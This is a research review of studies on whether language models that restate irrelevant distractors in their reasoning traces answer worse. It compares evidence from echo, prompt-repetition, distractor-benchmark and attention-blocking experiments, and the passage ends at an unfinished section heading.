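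The researchers also kept only two tokens constant while changing all the others. Several repetitions raised the probability of the second following the first from near zero to about 0.4 if the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 if other tokens separated them. In the pens problem, restating "the owner is 57" should strengthen the link from "the owner is" to "57". It's less clear that it would make "57" more likely after "12 +", which shares no words with "the owner is".

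*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) found a similar relationship in spoken output, with less repetition of the surrounding words. The study tested two models that can listen and speak at the same time by inserting the word "purple", which had not come up before. Both models repeated the word more over the next 20 seconds when it had been inserted more times.

Repeated mistakes can affect answers too. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models four-option science questions after a fabricated conversation in which the assistant had already chosen a particular wrong option. About a third of the models' wrong answers would match the inserted mistake by chance. For Gemma-2-2B, 45% matched after two copies of the mistake, 94% after five and 98% after ten. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 64%, 72% and 77%.

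Each copy also added a turn to the conversation, and a run of identical answers sets a pattern for the next one. The inserted text was also a proposed answer, like a misleading hint. The owner's age is not a proposed answer, so a second copy of it could have a much weaker effect.

*When Context Changes* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of repeating text already in context. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B dialogues that stated a preference and later updated it, then asked for the current value. When they mentioned the old value again near the question, the model gave that value in 75.5–94.5% of cases. When they updated a different preference near the question instead, the model gave the old value in 16% of cases.

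The second mention also affected which old value the model chose. When a dialogue contained several old values, the repeated one accounted for at least 94.5% of the old-value answers in both Qwen and Llama. The other old values were also in the context, so presence alone can't explain the choice.

This is strong evidence that a second, nearby copy can matter, but the test changed both the number of copies and their position at once. A second mention could also mean that the speaker had gone back to the old preference. When the researchers explicitly marked it as historical, Qwen's error rate fell to 25.5%, so much of the original effect may have come from a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence. The remaining errors are relevant to dismissals because they occurred even though the text said the old value no longer applied.

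A model may respond differently to text it has written. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that chat-trained models' predictions were more concentrated on a few likely tokens after their own text than after text from other models. This does not show that a model is more likely to reuse details from its own text, but *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) suggests why it might be. It found that repetition had a stronger effect on sentences to which a model already assigned a high probability. A model's own output usually consists of such sentences.

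Tests of how earlier answers affect models have given mixed results. Liu and Chu placed each model's previous answer before the same question. Average accuracy fell from 74.1% to 69.8%, but the instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B accounted for the whole decline, falling from 80.8% to 53.2%. The other five models changed by four points or less. Nam and colleagues compared fabricated assistant turns with suggestions from the user. On controversial questions, models reversed their position in 28% of responses when the opposite view came from the assistant and 18% when it came from the user. In coding, the user's suggestion lowered accuracy more than five assistant mistakes did (45% versus 36%).

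Models also carry over material from their own earlier replies in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify 150 real chatbot conversations. It flagged excessive reliance on earlier responses in about 14% of turns, including one in which the chatbot confused a new location in a story with an old one. The classification doesn't show whether the same material would have had less influence if it had appeared in a user's message.

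Reasoning may reduce the influence of earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own past errors. Limiting Gemma3-12B to its most recent turns improved its performance on a long task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises this work as showing that the effect disappears when Qwen3 models reason before answering. However, those errors were in earlier turns, while self-priming concerns text the model has just written in its current trace.

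None of these experiments isolates the effect of a model restating a distractor that is already in its prompt. In the pens problem, a researcher could stop several traces just before the total and measure the probability of "57" with the restatement and with neutral text in its place. The researcher could then move the restatement to the end of the prompt, keeping its distance from the answer the same, to test whether its effect depends on being in the model's own trace.

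## When restating the input improves answers

Reusing text from the context can help a model as well as mislead it. A model that copies "3 boxes of 4 pens" into its trace may become more likely to use those numbers, which are the right ones. Several studies have found that models answer better when they restate a question before solving it, or when the prompt contains the question twice. Most of these studies used problems without distractors, so they don't show what happens when a model restates something irrelevant.

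### Echoes of the prompt

Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, studied "echoes", passages at the start of a trace that repeat or paraphrase the question. They trained a small classifier to detect echoes, using traces labelled by GPT-4.1. The classifier takes numerical representations of the question and the first 32 words of the trace, and it correctly classified 91% of held-out traces. It found echoes in 71–86% of GSM8K traces from three open-weight reasoning models. GSM8K questions contain no planted distractors, so these figures don't show how readily models restate irrelevant material.

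One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answered 63.8% of problems correctly when its trace had an echo and 57.2% when it didn't. The two groups contain different problems, and the researchers did not match them for difficulty. If the model tends to echo easier questions, the gap could appear even if echoing has no effect on accuracy.

They also measured how much more probable the model finds a trace with its echo than without it:

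ΔL = L(y_raw) − L(y_trim)

Here y_raw is the whole trace, y_trim is the same trace with the echo cut off, and L is the average log-probability the model assigns to each token. ΔL, the Echo Likelihood Gap, averaged 2.52 for correct traces and 2.44 for wrong ones, and a one-unit increase was associated with 27% higher odds of a correct answer. This is weak evidence that echoes help, because the difference of 0.08 is about a tenth of the standard deviation within each group. ΔL also counts the echo's own tokens, which are probably easy to predict because they repeat the question.

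Another version of the measure leaves those tokens out and is more relevant to self-priming:

ΔL_suffix = L(s | x, e) − L(s | x)

In this formula, x is the question, e is the echo and s is the reasoning after it. The gap was 1.14 for correct traces and 1.29 for wrong ones, so the echo made each later token on average about 3.1 times as likely in correct traces and 3.6 times in wrong ones. Hao and colleagues suggest that echoes may act as a kind of "confirmation bias" that slightly strengthens flawed reasoning.

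However, the passages they removed as echoes averaged 219 tokens, while the echoes in their GSM8K training data added only about 39 tokens to a solution. The removed passages may therefore have included the first steps of the solution. Cutting those steps would make the later ones less likely even if the restatement had no effect.

The proposed explanation for the benefit is that an echo, or restatement of the question, refocuses the model's attention on the problem. In the network's last layer, correct traces did show more attention to their opening passage than wrong traces. But the difference was 3.3 percentage points in traces with an echo and 3.4 points in traces without one, so it doesn't seem to depend on restating the question.

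### Reminders and training

The strongest evidence in *Echoes as Anchors* comes from an intervention on GSM8K traces that had ended in wrong answers. Hao and colleagues cut each trace off halfway and had the model continue, either directly or after the inserted words "now I need to look back at the question again:". Both versions used the same random seeds. The table shows how often the new answer was correct.

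| Model | Direct continuation | After the reminder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.85% | 26.22% | 10.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.34% | 29.27% | 7.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (not trained to reason) | 10.56% | 10.56% | none |

The direct continuations show how many failed traces would have succeeded on a second try anyway, so the gains are not just the result of retrying. But the gains are based on few traces. The percentages are consistent with 164 traces per reasoning model, which would make the gains 17 and 13 extra correct answers.

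The reminder also prompts the model to go back to the question without restating it, though the researchers observed that the continuations did revisit the original quantities. Since the other version had no inserted text, a phrase such as "Let me check my work" might have helped just as much. Because every trace in the experiment had failed, the results can't show how often the same reminder would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

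A related method, Echoic Prompting, inserts a reminder and then the question itself after the model has reasoned for a while. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B did better with this method than with generic words such as "So" and "Hmm" inserted into its reasoning. This comparison partly separates the effect of repeating the question from the effect of interrupting the model.

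Hao and colleagues also trained models to echo. They had a larger model write solutions to about 7,000 GSM8K problems and made two versions of the set, one with solutions that began by restating the question and one without the restatements. They fine-tuned the same models on each version. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.2% on GSM8K with echoes and 90.8% without them, and Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% with echoes and 90.3% without. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B did worse with echoes under strict scoring (78.2% versus 80.5%) and about the same under looser scoring. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, all three models scored 1.9 to 11.8 points higher with echoes.

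This comparison is fairer than sorting traces by whether they happen to contain an echo, because both versions cover the same problems. But the solutions with echoes were also longer, averaging 175 tokens compared with 136, and a longer trace gives a model more computation before it answers.

### Recalling related facts

Extra computation can help even when the text is meaningless. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash factual questions and replaced its reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which asks for things like a book's author. Writing the phrase only once helped less.

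In one example, a model was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, it answered 2019. With reasoning, it restated the question, planned a web search it could not carry out, and gave the correct year, 2018. With filler of the same length, it also answered 2018, which suggests that the restatement helped only by making the trace longer.

But filler never matched real reasoning, so the content of the trace mattered too. The model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning but succeeded after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues call this "factual priming". To test it, they extracted the facts from each trace and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then turned reasoning off and gave the model the remaining facts. This short list restored most of the benefit of reasoning, measured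 by how often at least one of up to 100 attempts was correct, and did considerably better than filler of similar length.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also supports the idea that reasoning helps models reach knowledge they already have. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts the models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–15% of those they had not stored.

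The recalled facts can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each fact in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Question difficulty could explain much of these gaps, since a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get both the intermediate facts and the answer wrong.

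The researchers compared traces for the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy in traces with false facts against its accuracy in traces without them, and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference, the expected slope would be 1, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. This supports a real effect, but sampling noise could also lower the slope, because some questions had as few as ten traces of each kind.

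When the researchers kept only traces that contained facts, all of them correct, accuracy rose modestly, from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

Factual priming shows that what a model writes in its trace can change its answer. It differs from self-priming because the facts came from the model's training, and the researchers removed restatements of the question. The harmful facts were also false, not merely irrelevant.

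### Repeating the whole prompt

Putting the problem in the prompt twice tests the effect of repetition without requiring the model to write the restatement itself. A language model processes text in order, so it first processes "The owner is 57" before it reaches the question about pens. When it processes that sentence again in the second copy, the question is already in context. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) describes this as a "bidirectional" understanding of the question. In principle, the second copy could even make a distractor easier to dismiss.

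In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested seven models by sending each prompt twice in a row. When they told the models not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. The largest gains were on tasks that involve finding one item in a list. Asked for the 25th of 50 names, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21.33% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated content.

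When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt produced 5 significant gains, 1 significant loss and 22 results with no clear difference. The significance threshold was 10%, so chance alone would produce about three significant results in 28 tests. Leviathan and colleagues expected little benefit here because reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt anyway. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other ways reasoning could make a second copy unnecessary.

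In *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*, Akhmedova reports a similar pattern in 13 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeating the prompt raised accuracy on the list-of-names task by 46 points in models without reasoning and 10.4 points in models with it. Thirteen of the 15 significant losses across all the tests were in reasoning models. The source is a blog post from orq.ai, which sells access to language models, and each test used only 100 questions.

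The effect also depends on what the second copy contains. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), repeating only the question, not the passage it was about, three or five times changed accuracy by two points or less.

Whether the copy is in the prompt or the trace seems to matter less. In *EchoPrompt*, Mekala, Razeghi and Singh (2023) compared having Codex repeat each question before answering it with putting the repeated version in the prompt. Codex scored 63.5% on GSM8K when it wrote the copy and 63.4% when the copy was in the prompt. When the copy was a rephrasing, it scored 65.9% and 64.2%, respectively. If the same is true of restated distractors, a second copy would do about as much harm in the prompt as in the trace.

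Further repetition did not help. When Codex repeated the question three times, its GSM8K score fell to 59.8%, though its score on an easier set of arithmetic problems barely changed. Mekala and colleagues noticed that the model's later reasoning also became repetitive.

### When the restated text is irrelevant

Restating any text may make a model more likely to use it, which would help when the text is relevant and do harm when it is not. This could explain both these benefits and self-priming.

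*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested whether advice could change a model's answer. Showing the model its own earlier reasoning and answer reduced the effect of bad advice on correct answers by 16–22 points. It also made the model correct its mistakes 40 points less often when the advice was correct but came without an argument. Because the replayed text included the model's earlier answer, the model may simply have been sticking to that answer.

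Copying the right material can also help when the input contains a lot of wrong material. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) found that small models became worse at looking up an entry in a long list after reasoning about a mathematics problem. They trained models to copy relevant passages word for word while reasoning, and used software to prevent copying errors. One model's accuracy on short versions of the lookup task rose from 23.0% to 97.6%, though some of that gain may have come from the rest of the training.

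*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines traces on long arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant descriptions. Correct traces copied more of the necessary facts and less of the padding than wrong ones. The reconciliation predicts this pattern, but a model that had already worked out which facts it needed would also show it.

*EchoPrompt* provides a more direct test, because Mekala and colleagues also used the 4,000 GSM-IC problems, each of which includes an irrelevant sentence. Restating the question improved accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 7.5 points, although they had thought their method might be especially vulnerable here because it makes the model repeat the distractor. For example, with four worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.8%. That gain is similar to the 2.4–4.8 points they found on ordinary GSM8K problems,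 although the two sets differ in more than their distractors.

So restating a distractor does not necessarily make a model's answers worse, at least when the model also restates the relevant facts. The result is still compatible with self-priming, because the experiment measured only the net effect. The 4.4-point gain could mean that restating the relevant facts added 6 points and restating the distractor took away 1.6, or that restating the distractor did no harm.

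Separating the two requires having the model restate only the relevant facts. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) had LLaMA-2-70B-chat extract the relevant parts of each GSM-IC problem before solving it. Accuracy rose by about 12% with random distractors and 10% with on-topic ones. These gains are larger than those in *EchoPrompt*, but the model was different. It also solved the problem from the extracted text, so the method removed the original distractor as well as the restated copy.

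## Whether distractors lower accuracy and appear more often in wrong answers

Distractors lower the accuracy of most models, by anything from almost nothing to tens of percentage points. Each loss is a total effect, combining the distractor's direct effect with any effect of self-priming. Distractors also appear more often in responses that end in wrong answers. Self-priming would produce that pattern, but so would hard questions that lead to both more mentions and more errors.

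### Losses across eleven datasets

Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models on NoisyBench, which has 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets. Some questions require finding facts in supplied documents, some require reasoning in mathematics, science or logic, and some require using software tools to handle a customer's request. The rest test for social bias or attitudes such as a wish to survive. Every question comes in four versions: clean, with random documents, with random chat history, and with a hard negative. The table gives average scores for four of the models.

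| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

All seven models scored lower with every kind of distractor, and lowest with hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38.3% of the score it got without distractors, and the small DeepSeek model lost 80.6%.

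These percentages look larger than the typical loss because the averages are harmonic means, which give the lowest scores the most weight. The small DeepSeek model's score on one tool-use dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which alone pulls its average down sharply. With ordinary averages, its score falls 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls 29%, from 80.2 to 57.0. For many of the datasets, a question counted as solved if any of several attempts was right, so the losses on single attempts may differ.

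Distractors lowered accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on the 2025 AIME, but from 87.3 to 37.4 on Musique, which requires combining facts from several passages. One likely reason is that a passage about a similar person or place can supply a wrong answer directly, unlike a document about a mathematical concept. When Lee and colleagues sorted distractors into five groups by similarity to the question, accuracy fell and traces got longer as similarity rose.

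Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a document search and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean questions but lowered them when there were distractors. They suggest that partial conclusions based on a distractor re-enter later planning steps, which is close to self-priming. But they also observed that models with tools kept running searches and collecting more irrelevant text, which could have lowered the scores by itself.

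To examine how distractors cause errors, they measured attention, the weight a network gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. They tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking on simple counting problems from Gema and colleagues. One problem mentions a cat and a dog, then adds an irrelevant probability about the animals' weights. Strong attention to the distractor was much more common with wrong answers than with right ones.

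This is weak evidence about cause, because a model that has already started calculating with the animals' weights has to attend to them. The comparison also doesn't show whether a copy of the distractor in the trace has any effect beyond that of the original in the prompt.

### An economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, measured the effect of a single distractor on much harder problems, using an exam of 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Every problem has a clean version and a version with an irrelevant passage that seems relevant. The passage typically adds 37 words to a problem of about 226. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request for an explanation, giving 45,402 scored responses.

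The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points. The loss was 17.1 points after excluding, for each model, the problems it never solved in any clean attempt, since accuracy on those could not fall. The experiment had no control with 37 words of neutral text, so some of the loss could come from the extra length, though such a small addition probably doesn't explain much of it.

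Models that reason by default lost about as much as the others.

| Type of model | Number | Clean | With irrelevant passage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 points |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 points |
| Has no reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 points |

The differences in loss are small enough to be due to chance. Akimitsu treats this as a failure to find a difference, not as proof that the groups are equally vulnerable. The comparison also depends on how loss is measured. Models that reason by default lost 17% of their correct answers and models with no reasoning mode lost 31%, but the losses are again similar when measured in odds.

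Distractors did not cause reasoning models to lose more accuracy than other models, as might be expected if writing a long trace made distractors more harmful overall. This doesn't rule out self-priming, because helpful and harmful restatements could cancel out. Models without a reasoning mode can also restate distractors in their visible answers. When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, 58% of responses still contained one.

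Asking for an explanation raised accuracy, but the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about the same amount with or without that request. The drop was 11.6 points without the request and 13.1 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

A second model, Grok 4.3, graded the explanations. The passage reduced the share with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share in which the answer followed from the reasoning barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. So the models usually made the mistake in their explanation, not just in the final answer. Self-priming could cause this, but so could choosing the wrong approach early on. Models that reason by default used about the same number of reasoning tokens with the passage as without it, so the errors didn't require longer traces.

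### Irrelevant rules in a logic puzzle

Some models can ignore far more irrelevant text when it is easy to recognise. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models a chain of four rules of the form "if A then B" and asked whether the last item in the chain was true. They mixed in 1 to 128 irrelevant rules, with random labels instead of meaningful names. Each model had 20 trials at each number of irrelevant rules.

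Several models, including the reasoning models gpt-oss:20b and qwen3.5-9b, answered every trial correctly even with 128 irrelevant rules. Three others fell to 80% with that many. Another reasoning model, deepseek-r1:14b, had the largest drop, to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. Islam and colleagues did not test it with more because they stopped testing most models once accuracy fell below 95%.

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of accuracy. A score of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 43% to 82%, and even a perfect score is compatible with one of about 84%.

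The correct answer in this test was also always "True", so a model could get full marks by always answering "True". This is a concern for the models without reasoning training, because they almost always failed a separate test with contradictory rules, usually answering "True" when the correct answer was "Indeterminate". It is less of a concern for gpt-oss:20b, which answered 72.5% of the contradictory sets correctly.

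The irrelevant rules are easy to ignore because they share no labels with the chain. A model can start from the given fact and follow matching labels from one rule to the next without having to work out which rules are relevant. In an economics problem, however, the model has to work out which facts matter before it can set up the calculation, and a plausible distractor can mislead it. The distractor's similarity to the problem therefore seems to matter more than the amount of irrelevant text.

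### Distractors in the steps of a solution

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC, a benchmark of arithmetic problems in which the distractors are connected to the solution. It represents each problem as a network of quantities, with arrows showing which quantities depend on which others. A distractor is a quantity that isn't needed for the answer, but it can depend on quantities that are. In the pens problem, "The shop has 3 more pencils than pens" would be such a distractor.

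Because the correct steps are known, software can check whether a distractor has entered a solution. Yang and colleagues used three scores.

- **Path accuracy** requires a solution to include every necessary quantity and no irrelevant ones.
- **Step accuracy** also requires all of the arithmetic to be correct.
- **Answer accuracy** considers only the final answer.

Six models attempted problems with 1 to 15 distractors, with worked examples in the prompt. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 15 lowered step accuracy from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Path accuracy also fell. By contrast, much smaller models in the logic test scored perfectly with 128 distractors. This is what one would expect if connected distractors are harder to ignore, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

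Answer accuracy also declined but stayed relatively high. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the answer format, which the models learned from the worked examples. Another possible reason is that an irrelevant calculation need not affect the answer. A model that works out the number of pencils fails on path accuracy but can still give the right number of pens. The benchmark also uses arithmetic in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 4, so a wrong method would give the right answer about one time in five by chance.

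These results show that a distractor can enter a solution without making its answer wrong. They don't show how often this happens, because a solution also fails on path accuracy if it leaves out a necessary step.

### Mentions in right and wrong answers

Other researchers have directly counted mentions of the distractor by vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The distractor in these studies is usually an object or some writing in a picture, so the model puts it into words for the first time rather than copying it from the prompt.

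In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) started with 800 questions about images, mostly on mathematics and academic subjects. Annotators added distractors to 100 of the images by hand. GPT-5.5 then used these as examples to plan similar edits for the other images, and an image generator made the edits. Each distractor had to be true, plausible and irrelevant to the answer. The researchers checked every image by hand and kept 506 for their benchmark, Distract-Bench.

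They compared two base models with versions trained to reason. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost, followed by the percentage of its responses that mentioned the distractor.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | All responses | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (base) | 6.3 | 19.0% | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| MMR1 | 8.1 | 31.4% | 27.3% | 44.0% |
| MM-Eureka | 9.7 | 21.9% | 16.8% | 35.2% |
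| R1-OneVision | 10.7 | 25.1% | 16.1% | 39.3% |
| Vision-R1 | 11.1 | 19.0% | 12.0% | 32.6% |
| OpenVLThinker | 12.8 | 26.5% | 21.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-VL (base) | 1.2 | 37.5% | 35.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 4.0 | 38.9% | 32.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 22.5% | 13.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 18.4% | 9.1% | 53.4% |

All six reasoning versions lost more accuracy than their base models, though some of the differences are small. MMR1's extra loss of 1.8 points, for example, amounts to nine images. But when Sun and colleagues applied blur, noise and similar damage to the same 506 images, the reasoning versions on average kept slightly more of their accuracy than the base models did, so they were not more fragile in general.

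Every model mentioned the distractor more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. GPT-5 had one of the largest gaps and mentioned it in 53.4% of wrong responses and 9.1% of correct ones. These figures count only mentions in its visible responses, because OpenAI does not release GPT-5's full reasoning trace.

Sun and colleagues also report a "harmful reference rate", the percentage of all responses that mention the distractor and are wrong. It was 8.9% for the Qwen2.5-VL base model and 9.9–15.2% for its reasoning versions. They take the higher rates as a sign that reasoning models more often treat distractors as evidence. However, this rate also rises when a model makes more mistakes for any other reason. Vision-R1 mentioned distractors in 19.0% of its responses, the same as the base model, and in a slightly smaller share of its wrong responses than the base model did. Its harmful reference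 rate was still higher, at 11.1%, because it gave more wrong answers.

The models that mentioned distractors most did not lose the most accuracy. Among the reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL, MMR1 mentioned them most but lost the least accuracy. The two Qwen3-VL models mentioned them more than any other model, and the base version lost only 1.2 points. The comparison can't rule out self-priming because these models differ in many other ways, but it shows that a model can mention distractors often without losing much accuracy.

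### How difficulty can make mentions look harmful

Suppose a researcher runs a model 500 times on hard questions and 500 times on easy ones, with a distractor in every prompt. Suppose also that mentioning the distractor has no effect on the answer. The model is wrong in 30% of the hard runs and 10% of the easy runs, whether or not it mentions the distractor. But it mentions the distractor far more often on hard questions, perhaps because it considers more of the prompt when it is unsure.

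| Questions | Runs with a mention | Errors | Runs without a mention | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 450 | 135 (30%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Easy | 150 | 15 (10%) | 350 | 35 (10%) |
| All | 600 | 150 (25%) | 400 | 50 (12.5%) |

Across all runs, the error rate is twice as high when the model mentions the distractor. This is because three-quarters of the runs with a mention are on hard questions, compared with one-eighth of the runs without one. Stopping the model from mentioning the distractor would not prevent any errors.

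Difficulty could have a similar effect in Distract-Bench. The Qwen2.5-VL base model was wrong on 20.0% of the original images and 26.3% of the edited ones, so most of its wrong answers probably had little to do with the distractor. If the model also described more of the image when a question was hard, the distractor would appear more often in those wrong answers.

Difficulty could explain all of GPT-5's gap only if it were closely linked to mentions. From the table, about 61% of its responses with a mention were wrong, compared with 13% of those without one. In the invented example, the model mentions the distractor three times as often on hard questions as on easy ones. If mentions had no effect on GPT-5, it would need to mention distractors about six times as often on questions it would get wrong anyway as on those it would get right. That is possible, but it seems more likely that some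 of the wrong answers relied on the distractor.

Even so, relying on a distractor is not the same as self-priming, because the model may have been going to use the distractor before mentioning it.

A fairer test would run each question many times and compare only runs of the same question. This would remove the effect of differences in difficulty between questions, but runs of the same question could still differ. For example, the model might misread the image in some runs, fail to find a good answer, and turn to the distractor for that reason.

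### The distractor's share of a trace

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, describe a trace that may be an example of this. The model had to classify an image of a ray into one of nine categories, including fish and vehicle. It correctly answered "Fish" for the original image. After the researchers added a tyre, the model mistook the ray for a sea slug, which fit none of the categories, and chose "Vehicle" because of the tyre. The tyre may have contributed to the misidentification, but the model seems to have relied on the tyre as a result of that mistake.

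The example comes from Idis, a dataset of images with one to four added distractors. In one part, which uses 4,050 original photographs, models classify the main object in an image. The added objects may suit the main object's category, belong with a different category, or have no strong link to any category. For example, a birdcage suits a picture of a bird but conflicts with a picture of a vehicle. Conflicting objects reduced accuracy most, while objects that suited the category did little or no harm. The other part uses mathematics problems with diagrams.

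Instead of recording only whether a trace mentioned the distractor, Bae and colleagues measured how much of the trace was about it. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, list the features named in each trace, such as "long tail" or "feather", and assign each to a category. They then calculated

distractor share = features linked to the distractor ÷ all features named

The measure depends somewhat on how the features are extracted. The results correlated at about 0.8 with those from a different prompt or language model, but at only 0.48 with those from simple word matching.

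Adding more distractors raised this share without changing the total number of features much. The share was also closely linked to accuracy. With conflicting objects, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right more than 97% of the time when the distractor's share was below 20%, and almost never right when it was above 50%.

The link between distractor share and wrong answers comes partly from how the share is measured. The word "vehicle" counts as a vehicle feature, so stating the wrong answer, "the main object is a vehicle", raises a trace's distractor share. Any reasons given for that answer raise it further. A high share would therefore go with wrong answers even if the model had chosen the answer first and justified it afterwards.

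### Blocking attention to parts of the trace

Bae and colleagues tested whether the trace affected the answer. They let the model finish its trace, then had it answer with no further reasoning while they blocked attention from the answer to the words in the trace that described the distractor. The model could still use the image and the rest of the trace. Accuracy improved. Blocking attention to words about the main object lowered accuracy, so the improvement was not just a result of disrupting the network.

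This is stronger evidence than a count of mentions, because the answers changed when the researchers changed the model's access to the words. It shows that the model used those words when answering, and that they could make it favour the distractor even though the image was still available.

But the experiment doesn't measure self-priming as defined here. The blocked words could include "vehicle" in a sentence that had already stated the wrong conclusion, and hiding a conclusion can change the answer whether or not earlier mentions of the tyre led to it. The model also didn't rewrite the reasoning after the first mention, so any influence that mention had on later steps remained. And as Bae and colleagues point out, information about the blocked words may already have spread to the network's representations of other tokens.

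They also tested a prompt that told the model to identify the main object first and reason only from that object's features. The prompt lowered the distractor's share of the trace in all four models they tested and raised accuracy on the Idis photographs by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

The gains were larger for misleading photographs in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds can suggest the wrong type of bird. With a similar prompt, accuracy on those photographs rose by 1.8 to 4.0 points. Across all the photographs, it rose by only 0.1 to 1.0 points, because two of the models did slightly worse when the background pointed to the right answer. The instruction could also have changed which parts of the image the models used, so these results don't show that fewer mentions caused the gains.

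### Distractors in text and in images

Models restate irrelevant text much more often than they mention irrelevant objects in an image. Bae and colleagues compared the two kinds of distractor on the mathematics problems, using Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The text distractors were plausible mathematical statements added to the question, and the visual ones were extra figures beside the diagram.

| Distractors | Traces that mention them | Mentions per trace | Share of words in sentences that mention them |
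|---|---|---|---|
| 1 visual | 24.7% | 4.7 | 2.5% |
| 4 visual | 25.6% | 4.8 | 2.5% |
| 1 text | 94.6% | 48.6 | 22.8% |
| 4 text | 97.3% | 105.6 | 35.7% |

This strongly supports the first premise of self-priming, that models restate distractors, at least when the distractor is a plausible statement in the question. Both kinds of distractor lowered accuracy. About three-quarters of traces never mentioned the visual distractors, so some of their effect probably did not depend on restatement.

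Bae and colleagues suggest that text distractors have a cumulative effect, because each restated copy may lead the model to return to the distractor. This is similar to self-priming, though they were explaining why text distractors made traces longer and visual ones did not. When the number of text distractors rose from one to four, sentences that mentioned a distractor accounted for 89% of the extra words. A stricter count of only the phrases about the distractor gave 41%.

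With four text distractors, about 92% of the model's attention while writing these traces went to the trace itself and 7% to the prompt. This mostly reflects the length of the trace. The prompt made up only about 6% of the context, so its tokens received slightly more attention than average. If the same is true of the distractor's own tokens, a copy in the trace would not get more attention than the original just because the model wrote it. Repeating the distractor dozens of times could still increase the total attention it receives.

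## What happens when researchers edit the reasoning trace

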